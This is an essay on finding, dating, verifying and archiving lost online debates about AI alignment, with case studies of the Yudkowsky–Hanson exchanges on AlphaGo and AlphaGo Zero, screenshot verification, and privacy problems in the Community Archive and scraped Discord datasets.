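A deleted post may survive as a copy elsewhere, so the auditor should record the state of the original and the existence of a copy separately. The most important figure is the number of posts deleted with no copy. Facebook shows much the same notice for a deleted post as for one the viewer isn't allowed to see, so the auditor will have to mark some Facebook links as unknown unless a friend of the author can check them. A live post may also have lost its replies, which the auditor should record in a separate column.

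Estimates of loss can fall a great deal when someone looks for copies. In the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten*, staff checked 5.4 million of Pew's web links against the Wayback Machine. About one in four was dead, but only one in ten was dead with no archived copy. *Evaluating Methods to Rediscover Missing Web Pages from the Web Infrastructure* (2009) describes an older study in which between 23% and 53% of the links in computer science papers failed, until a partly manual search cut the missing share to 3%. Other searches recover less. In *Archiving URLs*, Gwern mentions someone who checked bookmarks from 1997 by hand and found 91% dead, with copies of only half of those. Links to social platforms will probably do worse than links to papers, because web archives have trouble reading those platforms.

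The auditor can test a random sample of links instead of all of them. With a sample of 200, the result will usually be within seven percentage points of the true share lost. But the sample covers only posts that somebody linked to. Deletion is most common in the first few days, and posts their writers deleted then were probably gone before anyone could cite them.

### Estimating the total from two lists

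We can estimate the total number of threads the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Here is an invented example. One person compiles a list of 40 alignment threads from links in LessWrong posts. Another compiles 30 by asking people who took part in the discussions. Ten threads are on both lists. The second person therefore found a quarter of the first person's threads. If they had the same chance of finding every other thread, their 30 are about a quarter of the total:

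40 × 30 / 10 = 120

The two lists together contain 60 different threads (40 + 30 − 10), which leaves an estimated 60 on neither list. This estimate is very rough because the lists share only ten threads. Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, gives about 115 threads in total, with a 95% range of roughly 70 to 160.

The doubtful assumption is that every thread has the same chance of being found. Famous threads tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are really 190 threads, of which 10 are famous:

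| Threads | Really exist | First list | Second list | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Obscure | 180 | 30 | 24 | 4 | 180 |
| All together | 190 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 120 |

The lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, so the formula again gives 120, which is 70 too few. Six of the ten shared threads are so famous that almost any compiler would have included them, which makes both lists look more thorough than they are. Estimating famous and obscure threads separately gives the right answer here. In practice the compilers would need some outside measure of fame, such as the author's following at the time, and the four obscure threads on both lists are too few for a firm estimate.

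Using the same source for both lists also inflates the overlap. When the Internet Archive checked Pew's links, the Wayback Machine seemed to have saved nearly every dead page from the last three years of the sample, but only because it had taken in recent data from Common Crawl, the collection Pew had sampled. Two people who both start from LessWrong links would have the same problem. If instead one searched only Facebook and the other only Twitter, they would have almost no threads in common, and the formula would give far too high a total.

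This kind of adjustment cannot account for threads that nobody cited or remembers. A compiler could have found the 60 unlisted threads in the example but missed them. The Internet Archive describes a study by Old Dominion University with an equivalent limitation. The researchers sampled 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine's own index and found that about 65% were dead. All the dead pages had archived copies, because a page that the Wayback Machine had never saved could not be in the sample.

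Personal data exports could partly solve this problem. If several participants shared theirs, a researcher could see what fraction of their long exchanges appears on either list, though posts deleted before the export would still be missing.

### Whether the loss matters

Well-documented losses include the Facebook posts behind MIRI's essay on naturalized induction and some of Hanson's replies to Yudkowsky about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. croissanthology gives an example from outside alignment, a Facebook post by "Andrew Cord" that Scott Alexander answered quote by quote in an essay. Both the post and the page that held a partial copy are gone, so readers now know Cord's argument mainly through the passages Alexander chose to quote.

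Missing records can leave people arguing from memory about who believed what. On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, asking readers to check his recollections before he wrote a longer critique. OpenPhil is Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work with roots in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good. Yudkowsky believed that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, particularly in Oxford, had misjudged how soon advanced AI would arrive and how likely superintelligence was to end in disaster. He thought these judgements had controlled funding, and that the people who held them had promoted them at the expense of saner views. He had said such things in private and felt guilty that nobody had had the chance to refute them.

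In the discussion on LessWrong, one commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The hosts took the possibility of early advanced AI seriously but wanted to keep this quiet. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important without accepting that it was dangerous. If the commenter remembers correctly, public statements from that time may understate what some advisers thought. Readers cannot check the account because the commenter felt obliged to leave out names and details.

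This dispute is weaker evidence for preserving posts than it seems. The 2018 talk was private, so an archive of public posts would not contain it. Participants also argued about Ajeya Cotra's forecast of AI timelines, which anyone can still read. Old threads would help with the narrower question of what a particular person said they expected, in their own words and on a known date.

A month before Yudkowsky's post, the founders of the AI company Mechanize complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case for AI risk was hard to define (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They wanted to answer their critics but found "no single text that unifies the AI safety community". They chose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, as the closest thing to a standard case, then objected that it relied on parables and vague theory.

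Saving more threads would give Barnett and colleagues more to read, but someone would still have to write the unified account they want. Old posts could help with another of their complaints, though. Barnett and colleagues say that when new evidence seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, the two claim that the theory always allowed for it. They can't tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares are reinterpreting their past claims or whether those claims were always too vague to be proved wrong. Readers can only decide by checking the original wording, which may include posts from the years Yudkowsky spent writing on Facebook and Twitter.

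People may also spend time rediscovering objections that someone has already answered. When the Mechanize essay appeared on the EA Forum, one reader replied that Yudkowsky had anticipated its demand for empirical evidence in his early essays, and linked to a LessWrong page. The argument continued, but other readers could look up the earlier reasoning. Had Yudkowsky made the point only in a deleted Facebook comment, someone would have had to reconstruct it. Nobody knows how often this happens, and people also repeat objections whose answers are easy to find.

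The loss is probably less serious than it looks from the percentages, because people tend to repeat their strong arguments. Zubiaga found that although almost a fifth of the tweets were unavailable, 86.5% of the distinct words and 89.8% of the web addresses in them still appeared in the remaining tweets, because other people had posted similar things. The remaining text was also broadly representative of the original.

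Most chat is not worth keeping, since much of it is jokes, scheduling and guesses that the speaker drops a minute later. Pfeffer and colleagues assumed that people delete many tweets almost immediately because of typos or second thoughts. A figure of 18% for missing tweets gives each of these deleted tweets the same weight as a carefully reasoned objection.

The evidence about repetition comes mostly from news events, when thousands of people post nearly the same thing, whereas a long comment by one critic may have no near-duplicate. It is also risky to infer from the survival of strong arguments that the lost ones were weak, because readers are unlikely to notice a good argument that nobody repeated.

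When an author repeats an argument elsewhere, the main position is also more likely to survive than the replies, as the naturalized induction case showed. Someone who restates a prediction after the event may change its wording without meaning to. An auditor with limited time should therefore look first for copies of the dead links whose surrounding sentences mention an objection or a prediction.

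## Tracing an exchange whose original is hard to reach

A search for a lost argument usually starts from very little, such as a dead link or someone's memory that two people once argued on Facebook. A searcher can begin by working out who took part and when, then look for replies and summaries on the open web and check hand-compiled lists and wiki pages. The next steps are to look for archived copies of the exact address, search collections of tweets, and finally ask the participants. The quick steps come first because a name, date or address found early makes the slow ones easier.

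Most of what a searcher finds proves only that an exchange took place. They need a copy or a long quotation to show what somebody wrote. To show that nothing is missing, they also need a second independent copy or help from someone who was there.

### How each step works

A search can start with the participants' names, including the handles they used at the time, and the narrowest range of dates available. Events mentioned in an argument often date it better than memory does. Checking a date against those events can't prove that the exchange happened, but it can reveal a mistake, because people rarely comment on a result before it is public. Hand-made pages also get dates wrong. LessWrong's wiki page on the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson places a live event on "Wednesday June 30 2011", which was a Thursday, so a search for other accounts of it could cover both June 29 and June 30.

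The next step is to search the open web for people who answered. Useful searches combine the participants' surnames with the subject and the word "Facebook", or put a distinctive phrase in quotation marks, since critics tend to quote. A participant's account written within a few days is good evidence that the discussion took place and of what the writer thought afterwards, but weaker evidence of what the opponent said. Outsiders' summaries are weaker still, and five summaries that derive from the same post count as one source.

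Hand-made lists are useful mainly for the addresses in them. An entry suggests that the compiler once found something at that address, but a researcher can infer almost nothing from an omission.

A searcher who has the exact address can try it in the Wayback Machine and other web archives, along with variants such as the mobile version of a Facebook link or twitter.com in place of x.com. A readable capture is strong evidence that the text was at that address on that day, though it may lack the comments or a later edit. An empty result does not prove that the post never existed, because crawlers capture these sites poorly.

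Private archives sometimes hold material that public ones lack. Issa Rice, who has built several wikis and timelines about AI safety, pointed out that Gwern still linked to his own backups of some writings by a blogger called muflax. A search limited to Gwern's site found a few of them.

Tweet collections can help trace an argument made on Facebook, because people tweet about what they are writing. In one of his Facebook posts on AlphaGo, Yudkowsky quotes two of his own tweets. A collection that includes those tweets could confirm their wording and dates, but not the rest of the post.

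Asking the participants comes last because it takes up their time and because people answer precise questions better. "Do you still have your comments from 12 March 2016?" is easier to answer than "What did you say about AlphaGo?" A participant's data export is strong evidence of what that person wrote, whereas a recollection ten years later is weak evidence of what anyone wrote.

### Issa Rice's lists

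Rice compiled two lists that help readers find discussions. *List of discussions between Paul Christiano and Wei Dai* (Rice, 2018) covers two people who have written about alignment for many years. Christiano once led the team working on language model alignment at OpenAI, and Dai has posted to mailing lists since 1994 and to LessWrong since 2009. Rice followed it three weeks later with *List of discussions between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano*. Both lists are on the Cause Prioritization Wiki, which Rice started.

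Someone who remembers that two of these people disagreed, but not where, can start with the lists. According to an online bibliography, the Christiano and Dai discussions cover decision theory, metaethics and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it), among other subjects. An AI model wrote the bibliography's abstracts, so they are only a rough guide to what the lists contain. The bibliography also misprints "Christiano and" as "Christianoand" in one title, so a search for the exact title can miss it.

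Nobody appears to have published a count of the entries on either list that link to Facebook, or a test of whether those links still work. Any Facebook links from early 2018 are more than eight years old and may no longer work. The audit method described earlier would provide both the count and the test.

Other wikis help readers find the lists. The EA Forum's entry on Christiano recommends both. Issawiki's *List of disagreements in AI safety*, another of Rice's pages, contains the addresses of the Yudkowsky and Christiano list and of a blog post by Hanson about AlphaGo. These addresses are at the bottom, among links that Rice saved while clearing out his browser tabs. Such pages are therefore worth reading to the end, including any notes the compiler never tidied up.

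A list is more useful when its compiler explains what it leaves out. The main rule for mailing lists in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* is that Dai must have started the thread. The compiler warns that this probably misses substantive posts in other people's threads. Those replies may be what a searcher wants, and the warning makes it clear that they have to be looked for in threads Dai didn't start.

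Lists also depend on the few people who maintain them. In *Portfolio of Issa Rice*, Rice writes that he had difficulty finding contributors willing to put much work into the Cause Prioritization Wiki and that his own time was split between projects. LessWrong's page on the Yudkowsky and Hanson debate is fairly thorough. It marks two recordings of the 2011 event as dead links and points to a partial transcript. It includes their 2017 exchange about AlphaGo Zero but omits the 2016 one about AlphaGo, so a reader who trusted the page would think they had argued about Go only once.

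### The 2016 exchange about AlphaGo

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated "foom" at length in late 2008 on the blog they then shared. Foom is a very fast rise of one AI system to abilities beyond those of the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky thought a single team with a deep enough insight could cause it. Hanson expected progress to be spread across many companies that traded specialised components, so no team would get far ahead of the others.

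In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky wrote a long Facebook post during the match, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, republished it on 15 March. In a note in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) says he wrote the post after the second game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. That game began in the early afternoon of 12 March in Seoul, or the evening of 11 March in California. Someone looking for the original should therefore try 11 and 12 March, several days before the date on the copy.

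Most of the post is about facing a stronger player. AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. Yudkowsky suspected that professionals thought positions were even while Lee's chances steadily shrank. He took this as an accidental illustration of a danger with advanced AI, that people opposing something smarter may not know they have lost until the end.

Then AlphaGo made some strange moves and lost the fourth game. Yudkowsky added that this at least partly invalidated the post, and that the apparently close games might be a quirk of AlphaGo's search method. The surviving copy includes these additions, so it differs from what Facebook readers saw on the first day.

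The passage about Hanson does not depend on how the close games came about. In it, Yudkowsky argued that one company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else. As far as he knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the companies selling Go programs and had used very few of the refinements in the best open-source ones. It had reused Monte Carlo tree search, a well-known method of looking ahead through many possible continuations, but had otherwise mostly started from scratch. DeepMind had earlier used similar technology to learn dozens of Atari games without experts on each game.

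Yudkowsky also quoted an old reply in which Hanson said that AI companies in 2008 did not trade modules because their AI was terrible, and that they would start to as their AI improved. Yudkowsky said AI had since improved and companies were still not trading modules.

Readers can check that quotation in MIRI's book of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. The book includes the two men's comments at the end of each chapter and links to the original posts, where other people's comments appeared. The text has minor corrections, so the original posts are better for checking exact wording.

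Hanson answered Yudkowsky on Facebook, and the two discussed it there. Later that month Hanson wrote a blog post summarising the view he had come away with. They disagreed about how much a few insights into an AI's basic design matter compared with a large amount of detailed content. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* explains that a sudden jump in Go performance, even one inside DeepMind, would not persuade Hanson because Go is a single narrow task, whereas a city or country has to do well at many.

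Hanson's objection is a good one on the question of foom, since playing Go better than anyone gives a company little power over anything else. It is a weaker answer to Yudkowsky's narrower observation that DeepMind had not needed to trade components. Yudkowsky acknowledged a gap in his own evidence. The version of AlphaGo that DeepMind had publicly described learned partly from a large database of human games, so accumulated human skill had contributed something.

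A commenter under Hanson's blog post offered a comparison with Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers, which a program had recently mastered. The winning program had gained about 400 points in a year on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. About two of the changes added roughly 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. This progress came from many modest improvements, as Hanson's view would predict. Rice asked for similar detail about DeepMind, including how many designs it had tried and how good the second-best one was.

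Comments can also help to authenticate a copy. Another commenter under Hanson's post mocked Yudkowsky for writing that AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs". The same words appear in the Future of Life Institute's copy, in the addition about the fourth game, so the commenter had evidently read the amended post. The copy also contains the claim about the foom debate that Hanson was answering. Hanson's post and the Institute's copy therefore almost certainly concern the same Facebook post.

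### The 2017 exchange about AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without data from human games. Yudkowsky wrote about it on Facebook, and Hanson replied there. A few days later Yudkowsky's text appeared on MIRI's blog and on LessWrong. Hanson noted that the LessWrong copy was "minus my responses" and wrote a new reply for its readers.

AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself, using four of Google's specialised AI chips. It had one neural network where earlier versions had two. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky argued that this favoured his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, accumulated knowledge and components from many specialised companies were supposed to prevent rapid gains by a single lab. But DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and its program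 had improved. In two years, computers had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was losing interest in the contest. Yudkowsky had expected foom to come mainly from AI redesigning itself, but these gains had happened without that.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system, where a program can generate all the experience it needs. He replied that people had still needed centuries to learn it. Someone could argue that the real world contains many facts that are hard to learn however fast an AI thinks, and that an AI could not quickly absorb them from people. Yudkowsky wanted his opponents to write that assumption down so everyone could watch for evidence against it. He conceded that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that he would have lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

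Hanson had already accepted that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's. He began his new reply by saying that the debate was about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He argued that rapid progress in one domain is weak evidence for that, and that progress averaged over all domains had been slow.

He then put AlphaGo Zero in a family of simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, along with sorting methods and linear regression, a standard way to make predictions from data. Computer scientists have found many such tools, but most real problems require complicated combinations of them, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. Hanson said he had meant that architecture can matter a great deal in a simple tool but matters less than the many details in a complex system.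 Finding one more tool was therefore little evidence either way. Measuring how complex the most broadly capable systems are, starting with the human brain, would provide better evidence.

Yudkowsky introduced his summary of Hanson's position with "As I recall and as I understood", and Hanson limited the claim to complex systems in his answer. A reader who saw only the repost would think that Hanson dismissed architecture in general.

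One commenter objected that Hanson was treating the result as no evidence, when it was weak evidence for Yudkowsky. AlphaGo Zero had improved by removing complicated parts, which is different from adding one more tool. Hanson answered that he was counting it as one more tool added to the existing ones. The commenter seems right that a simple count misses something, because a tool that makes others unnecessary reduces the complexity Hanson was relying on. But one game is a small sample. Another reader, who leaned towards Hanson, said that a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex would change their mind.

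#### Checking the date

Hanson dated Yudkowsky's Facebook post to 17 October, but *Nature* published the AlphaGo Zero paper online on 18 October 2017, and DeepMind announced the result the same day. Time zones probably don't explain the difference, because *Nature* normally releases papers in the early evening in London, when it is morning on the same date in California.

Yudkowsky probably didn't see the paper early, since he introduced his view with "As others have also remarked", which suggests that people were already discussing the result in public. Hanson also seems to have typed the sentence in a hurry, since it contains two other small slips. The most likely date is 18 October or a day or so later. A search of Yudkowsky's profile should still include the 17th, in case Hanson's date was right.

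#### What survives

| Part of the exchange | What survives in public | Whose words |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's post, March 2016 | Full copy with later additions | Yudkowsky's |
| Facebook discussion, March 2016 | A blog post on the view Hanson came away with | Hanson's, written afterwards |
| Yudkowsky's post, October 2017 | Full copies on MIRI's blog and LessWrong | Yudkowsky's |
| Hanson's Facebook replies, October 2017 | No known copy | None |
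| Hanson's new reply, October 2017 | Full text on LessWrong, with comments | Hanson's |

The direct argument on Facebook is missing for both years. Hanson's later texts can't replace it, because he had time to improve his case and was writing for a different audience. Yudkowsky may also have answered him on Facebook, perhaps conceding something, and neither man's published text would show it. MIRI's copy at least ends with a link to a reply from Hanson, so readers know that he disagreed.

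The Facebook threads may still exist. A signed-in reader could look for them on Yudkowsky's profile around the dates above. If they are gone, personal data exports from Hanson and Yudkowsky could together restore most of the argument.

### A recent case: LeCun and Bengio

According to a single second-hand report by a news aggregator, LeCun and Bengio argued on Facebook in February 2026 about whether AI should have goals. The original post, a full copy or an account by either man would settle whether they did, but none seems to be available on the open web.

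A searcher can still test the details of such a report. One detail to check first is LeCun's job, which changed shortly before the supposed exchange. He joined Facebook in December 2013 to direct its new AI research lab. On 11 November 2025, Fortune (2025) still described his departure from Meta as a prospect. *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* (Ngo, 2026) reports that he announced that month that he was leaving to form his own startup. By 19 February 2026, *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* (Gairola, 2026) was calling him a former Meta scientist. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences also describes him as a former chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University.

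An account that presents LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist in February 2026 is out of date. The error is a reason not to trust the writer's paraphrase of a subtle argument, but it doesn't show that the exchange was invented, since the writer could have copied the job title from an old biography. The writer may also have given an old exchange a new date, because LeCun and Bengio debated instrumental convergence on Facebook in 2019.

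Sources can differ without any of them being wrong. Fortune says LeCun received the Turing Award in 2019, while the American Academy calls it the 2018 award. The organisers announced the 2018 award in March 2019.

A match between the report and the participants' known views is only weak evidence that the exchange took place. *AMI not AGI?* quotes a Paris talk that LeCun gave while he was still at Meta, in which he said that AI needs to plan its actions "so as to fulfill an objective". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* similarly summarises his view of safety in terms of objectives and built-in guardrails. Bengio has promoted an AI that would explain and predict things without goals of its own. The two could easily have argued about this in February 2026, but a person or language model familiar with their views could also have written a convincing summary of an argument that never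 took place.

If the aggregator quotes a sentence, the searcher can look for its exact words elsewhere, ignoring results that copy the aggregator. If it gives a date, a signed-in reader can check LeCun's and Bengio's Facebook profiles around that date, including comments on other people's posts. LeCun often publishes similar remarks on several platforms, so his other accounts are worth checking. Both men are easy to contact, and either could confirm the exchange by sending a link.

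Until then, a writer can cite the report as the aggregator's account of an unconfirmed discussion, but should not quote its paraphrases as LeCun's or Bengio's words or use it as evidence that either man has changed his position.

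## Copying a thread and deciding whether it may be published

It is best to save a thread worth keeping on the day it is found, because any participant can delete what they wrote at any time. Keeping a private copy doesn't commit anyone to publishing it, so the question of permission can wait.

### What to save

| Part of the thread | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Address of each post | Nobody can compare the copy with the original or look for it in a web archive |
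| Each author's handle and account number | Readers may mistake a later owner of the handle for the author |
| Date, time and time zone | Readers can't tell whether a prediction came before the event |
| Which post each reply answers | An answer to one critic looks like an answer to another |
| Edits | Critics of the first version seem to have misread the author |
| Quoted posts | "This is wrong" no longer refers to anything |
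| Images | Arguments made in a diagram disappear |
| Full addresses of links | Shortened links may fail, taking the evidence with them |

A copy of Yudkowsky's 2016 AlphaGo post that left out his later additions would make it look as if the commenter who mocked "superhuman with bugs" had invented the phrase.

A copy of a thread also needs a record of how it was made. *Social media evidence preservation guide*, from the archiving-tool vendor Tweet Archivist, recommends noting who collected the material, how they obtained it and what limited their access. It also advises keeping the original files unchanged and marking up only copies. Noting what failed to load is especially useful for a long Facebook thread, where a reader has to click many times to open every reply and can easily miss a branch.

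### Choosing a format

| Format | Completeness | Searching | Faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Only what was on the screen, without link addresses | Needs text recognition | Very easy |
| Saved page | Whatever had loaded, usually with links | Easy | Easy with a text editor |
| Web-archive file | The loaded page, its images and the server's responses | Needs special software | Harder, but possible for its maker |
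| Thread-unrolling site | One author's tweets in order, usually without replies | Easy | Hard for readers, but they have to trust the site |
| Official export | One person's posts, without most replies | Easy | Easy with a text editor |

A web-archive file, usually in WARC format, stores what the server sent so that software can replay the page later. A signed-in reader can make one with a browser extension such as ArchiveWeb.page and capture comments that public crawlers cannot reach. The file may also contain login details or private notifications, so the reader should not publish it whole.

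Who made a copy usually matters more than its format. People can alter any file on their own computer, but few could alter a capture held by the Internet Archive. If no public archive can save the page, a second person can copy it independently. Whoever made the copy can also publish the file's hash, a short string computed from the contents that changes if anyone edits them. A matching hash is evidence that the file hasn't changed since the hash was published, but it can't be used to detect a forgery made before then.

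For most debates, a web-archive file and a plain-text version giving the author and time of each post will be enough. Screenshots help when the layout affects the meaning.

### Checking a screenshot

Free websites such as Tweetgen can produce a convincing image of a tweet with any name, text and number of likes. In *Web Archives for Verifying Attribution in Twitter Screenshots*, Zaki, Nelson and Weigle (2025) gathered 400 screenshots shared on Twitter and classed 272 as real, 69 as fake and 59 as undetermined. Their examples of fakes are mostly political or comic, so fakes are probably rarer among screenshots of technical arguments.

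Zaki and colleagues' method searches the Wayback Machine for the original of a tweet shown in a screenshot. Software first extracts the handle, time and text from the screenshot. The time shown depends on the time zone of whoever took it, and time zones differ by up to 26 hours, so the software looks for archived tweets from up to 26 hours before or after that time. It then compares their wording with the screenshot.

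The search can be this narrow because Twitter has built the time of posting into each tweet's ID number since late 2010. The ID is the long number at the end of the tweet's address, and this formula converts it into milliseconds since the start of 1970:

time = ID / 4,194,304 (ignoring the remainder) + 1,288,834,974,657

One of the researchers' examples is a deleted tweet by the American politician Pam Keith, with the ID 1523141006509502470. The formula dates it to 03:21:29 UTC on 8 May 2022. The screenshot shows 11:21 PM on 7 May, which is the same minute in US Eastern time. Filtering by date and removing duplicates reduced the candidates from 16,950 archived tweets to 179. The formula also works on a dead link in an old LessWrong post, so it can date a missing tweet even if nobody kept the text.

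In a test on 1,571 screenshots of tweets, the Wayback Machine had readable copies of only 69 of the tweets, about 4%. The method found 64 of those and made no false matches when it required a text overlap of at least 80%. The researchers chose that threshold using the same screenshots, so the method may do slightly worse on new ones. The method also handles only single tweets.

So few tweets are archived that failing to find one is almost no evidence that a screenshot of it is fake. Asking whoever shared the screenshot for the tweet's address is often quicker than searching. Slack and private Facebook groups have no public archive, so someone else who could read the discussion has to confirm screenshots of them.

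### What a Twitter export contains

A personal data export is usually the fullest copy of one person's side of a thread. According to the guide included with Twitter's files, an export contains edited tweets and attached images. It also contains the account's ID number, which stays the same when the handle changes.

The export can include tweets deleted in the previous 14 days, so an author who regrets deleting a thread may be able to recover it. They should request the file at once, because it can take a few days to arrive, according to EFF.

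A Twitter export, like a Facebook export, leaves out other people's replies. But each reply it contains includes the ID of the tweet being answered, so someone with both participants' exports can put the messages back in order.

A person who liked an opponent's replies may have saved them without realising, because the file of liked tweets in a Twitter archive includes the text of those the account could still see. The archive also contains direct messages, including those the other person sent.

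The export also contains phone numbers, login records and a list of blocked accounts, so a participant who wants to help should send only the relevant tweets.

### Four approaches to permission

The simplest arrangement is for participants to agree to publication before they start, as they did for MIRI's 2021 Discord conversations. Everyone then knows strangers will read the result, and nobody has to trace a participant years later for permission. But people may write more guardedly, and this arrangement can't be used for an argument that has already happened.

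For an old public thread, an editor can publish a copy and offer to make changes on request, as happened with the 2019 Facebook debate on instrumental convergence. This is quick, and one participant who never answers cannot block publication. However, people who would object may not know that the copy exists. The editor should contact each participant, and should mark substantial edits so that readers can see if someone has improved their side of the argument after the fact.

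Authors can also upload their own posts. In *Upload to the Community Archive!* (September 2024), xiqo asked Twitter users to contribute their exports to a public collection. Shehata was pleased to realise that people would share their data if they benefited, so nobody had to trick them into it. Uploaders could not yet choose which tweets to include, but xiqo planned to add a filter.

Contributors to the Community Archive also uploaded other people's writing. By early 2025 the archive held 5.5 million tweets from contributors and 11 million tweets that they had liked. Many of the liked tweets must have come from people who had not been asked for permission. The archive aims to create a public-domain dataset, but contributors can give up rights only to their own writing.

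The last approach is to collect posts without asking. Chromeboard's *Community Archive Stream* (2025) describes a browser extension that sends the Community Archive the tweets its user sees. It had 130 users at the time. This method captures both sides of a debate, which exports rarely do, but the people who wrote the tweets no longer decide whether to contribute them. Anyone installing the extension should first check how it treats tweets from protected accounts they follow.

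### The Twitter Circle exposure

People who upload only their own tweets can still publish more than they meant to. SecurityWeek's *Private Tweets Exposed Due to Twitter Circle Security Bug* describes Twitter Circle as a feature for sharing tweets with up to 150 chosen users. Robison (2023), in *Twitter breaks its silence on bug that showed private tweets*, reports that in May 2023 Twitter admitted it had shown some of these tweets to a wider audience in April.

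In February 2025, alice discovered that the Community Archive was exposing Circle tweets, and describes the discovery in *Uncovering a Privacy Vulnerability in the Community Archive*. On 17 February, before uploading an export, alice asked xiqo whether the archive filtered out Circle tweets. He replied two days later that he had checked some of his own tweets, found none from Circles and assumed that exports left them out. On 20 February, alice searched the archive, quickly found many Circle tweets from several users and told him.

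The exports mixed Circle tweets with public ones without labeling them. xiqo's assumption was understandable, since Twitter's guide describes a separate file for Circle tweets. Twitter may have merged the files when it closed the feature in October 2023, but that is a guess.

On 9 March, xiqo proposed checking 1,000 tweets every 15 minutes through Twitter's service for displaying tweets on other websites. At that rate, he expected to check 360,000 tweets in 90 hours. On 17 March, alice found that the Circle tweets were still public and gave him 48 hours before disclosing the problem.

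About nine hours later, xiqo emailed contributors to say he had disabled downloads of the raw files and access to tweets from the affected dates. alice found that both measures were incomplete and that he had the dates wrong, because Twitter had begun testing Circles in May 2022. alice then published the account, apparently before the deadline, and advised contributors to delete their uploads.

The heading on one copy of alice's account gives the date 23 May 2026, but the text describes the situation "as of March 18, 2025". alice must have published it close to the earlier date, so anyone relying on the heading would place the disclosure 14 months too late.

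Nobody appears to have published how many tweets were exposed. The archive then had 246 contributors, and not all of them would have used Circles. *circle-filter*, by alice.mosphere.at, describes a later tool for removing Circle tweets from an export. The tool's documentation includes a log with 847 Circle tweets among 32,150 candidates (2.6%), though the log may be only an illustration.

The tool checks each tweet from the Circle period against Twitter's embedding service and removes any that the service reports as unavailable. This probably also removes some public tweets that their authors deleted after the export, but that is safer than publishing a private one.

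Contributors went 25 days without a warning after alice reported the problem. A short delay would have been reasonable, because snoopers would have learned where to look from an immediate announcement. But xiqo could have taken all tweets from 2022 and 2023 offline on the first day and restored the public ones later.

The risk isn't limited to Circles, because the likes file can include the text of any tweet the account could see, possibly including tweets from protected accounts. EFF's guide to saving tweets describes the contents of the main tweet file as already public, which is wrong for some people who used Circles. The guide's suggested method still avoids copying Circle tweets, because the Wayback Machine visits each tweet's address and cannot open one meant for a Circle.

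### Datasets scraped from Discord

*Discord Unveiled* (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest published collection of Discord messages, with 2.05 billion messages by 4.7 million users. The team, from the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, collected them without asking anyone's permission. It found 31,673 servers in Discovery, Discord's directory of public communities, took a random tenth of them, and copied every message it could reach, going back to 2015.

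Most of these messages have nothing to do with alignment. Gaming is the most common subject in the servers' descriptions, and bots wrote 17% of the messages. An alignment server listed in the directory would have had a one-in-ten chance of being sampled.

Aquino and colleagues replaced usernames with invented ones and account numbers with codes. They acknowledge that no such process can guarantee anonymity. They kept the text of the messages and named each file after its server's ID, so anyone who can read the server can search for a distinctive sentence and see who wrote it. People also mention each other by name in messages, and the method they describe would not remove those mentions.

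The researchers argue that Discord's terms, which every user accepts, make these servers public. Discord lets people preview listed servers without joining, but its developer policy bans scraping, so the team may not have had permission to publish the messages even though the API returned them.

In *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online* (May 2025), 404 Media doubted that anyone would be comfortable with years of their messages in a public file. It also described Searchcord, a separate tool that showed chat histories without anonymising them. It reported that the two releases caused some panic among server moderators and users.

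The users' objection is reasonable even though the servers were open. Someone who writes in a busy channel expects a few hundred people to see the message and then forget it. A searchable file lets a stranger collect everything that person wrote over nine years. An alignment historian rarely needs that much, since one discussion, used with its participants' permission, would usually be enough.

### Deleted posts and the public record

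Respecting deletion makes it easier for people to risk being wrong in public. A student who made a poor argument at nineteen may not want it to appear whenever an employer searches their name. People also delete posts because of harassment, and a copy can restart the harassment. If people learn that deletion never works, some will stop posting unfinished ideas where others can read them.

EFF argues for keeping a record because platforms preserve posts only while doing so is profitable, and tweets from social movements are already vanishing. Powerful people's words will survive anyway, so the posts lost will mostly be everyone else's. This supports saving ordinary people's posts, but EFF's method relies on people choosing to save their own.

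Alignment threads also raise a problem of accountability, because some people who argued about AI on Facebook later advised funders or ran laboratories, and their old forecasts help others judge their new ones. When a Facebook post disappears, its commenters may also lose arguments they wanted to keep.

Twitter has never promised much privacy for public tweets in its terms. In its 2018 privacy policy, it warned users that anyone in the world could see and search them immediately. But that warning did not give others permission to republish a tweet after its author deleted it.

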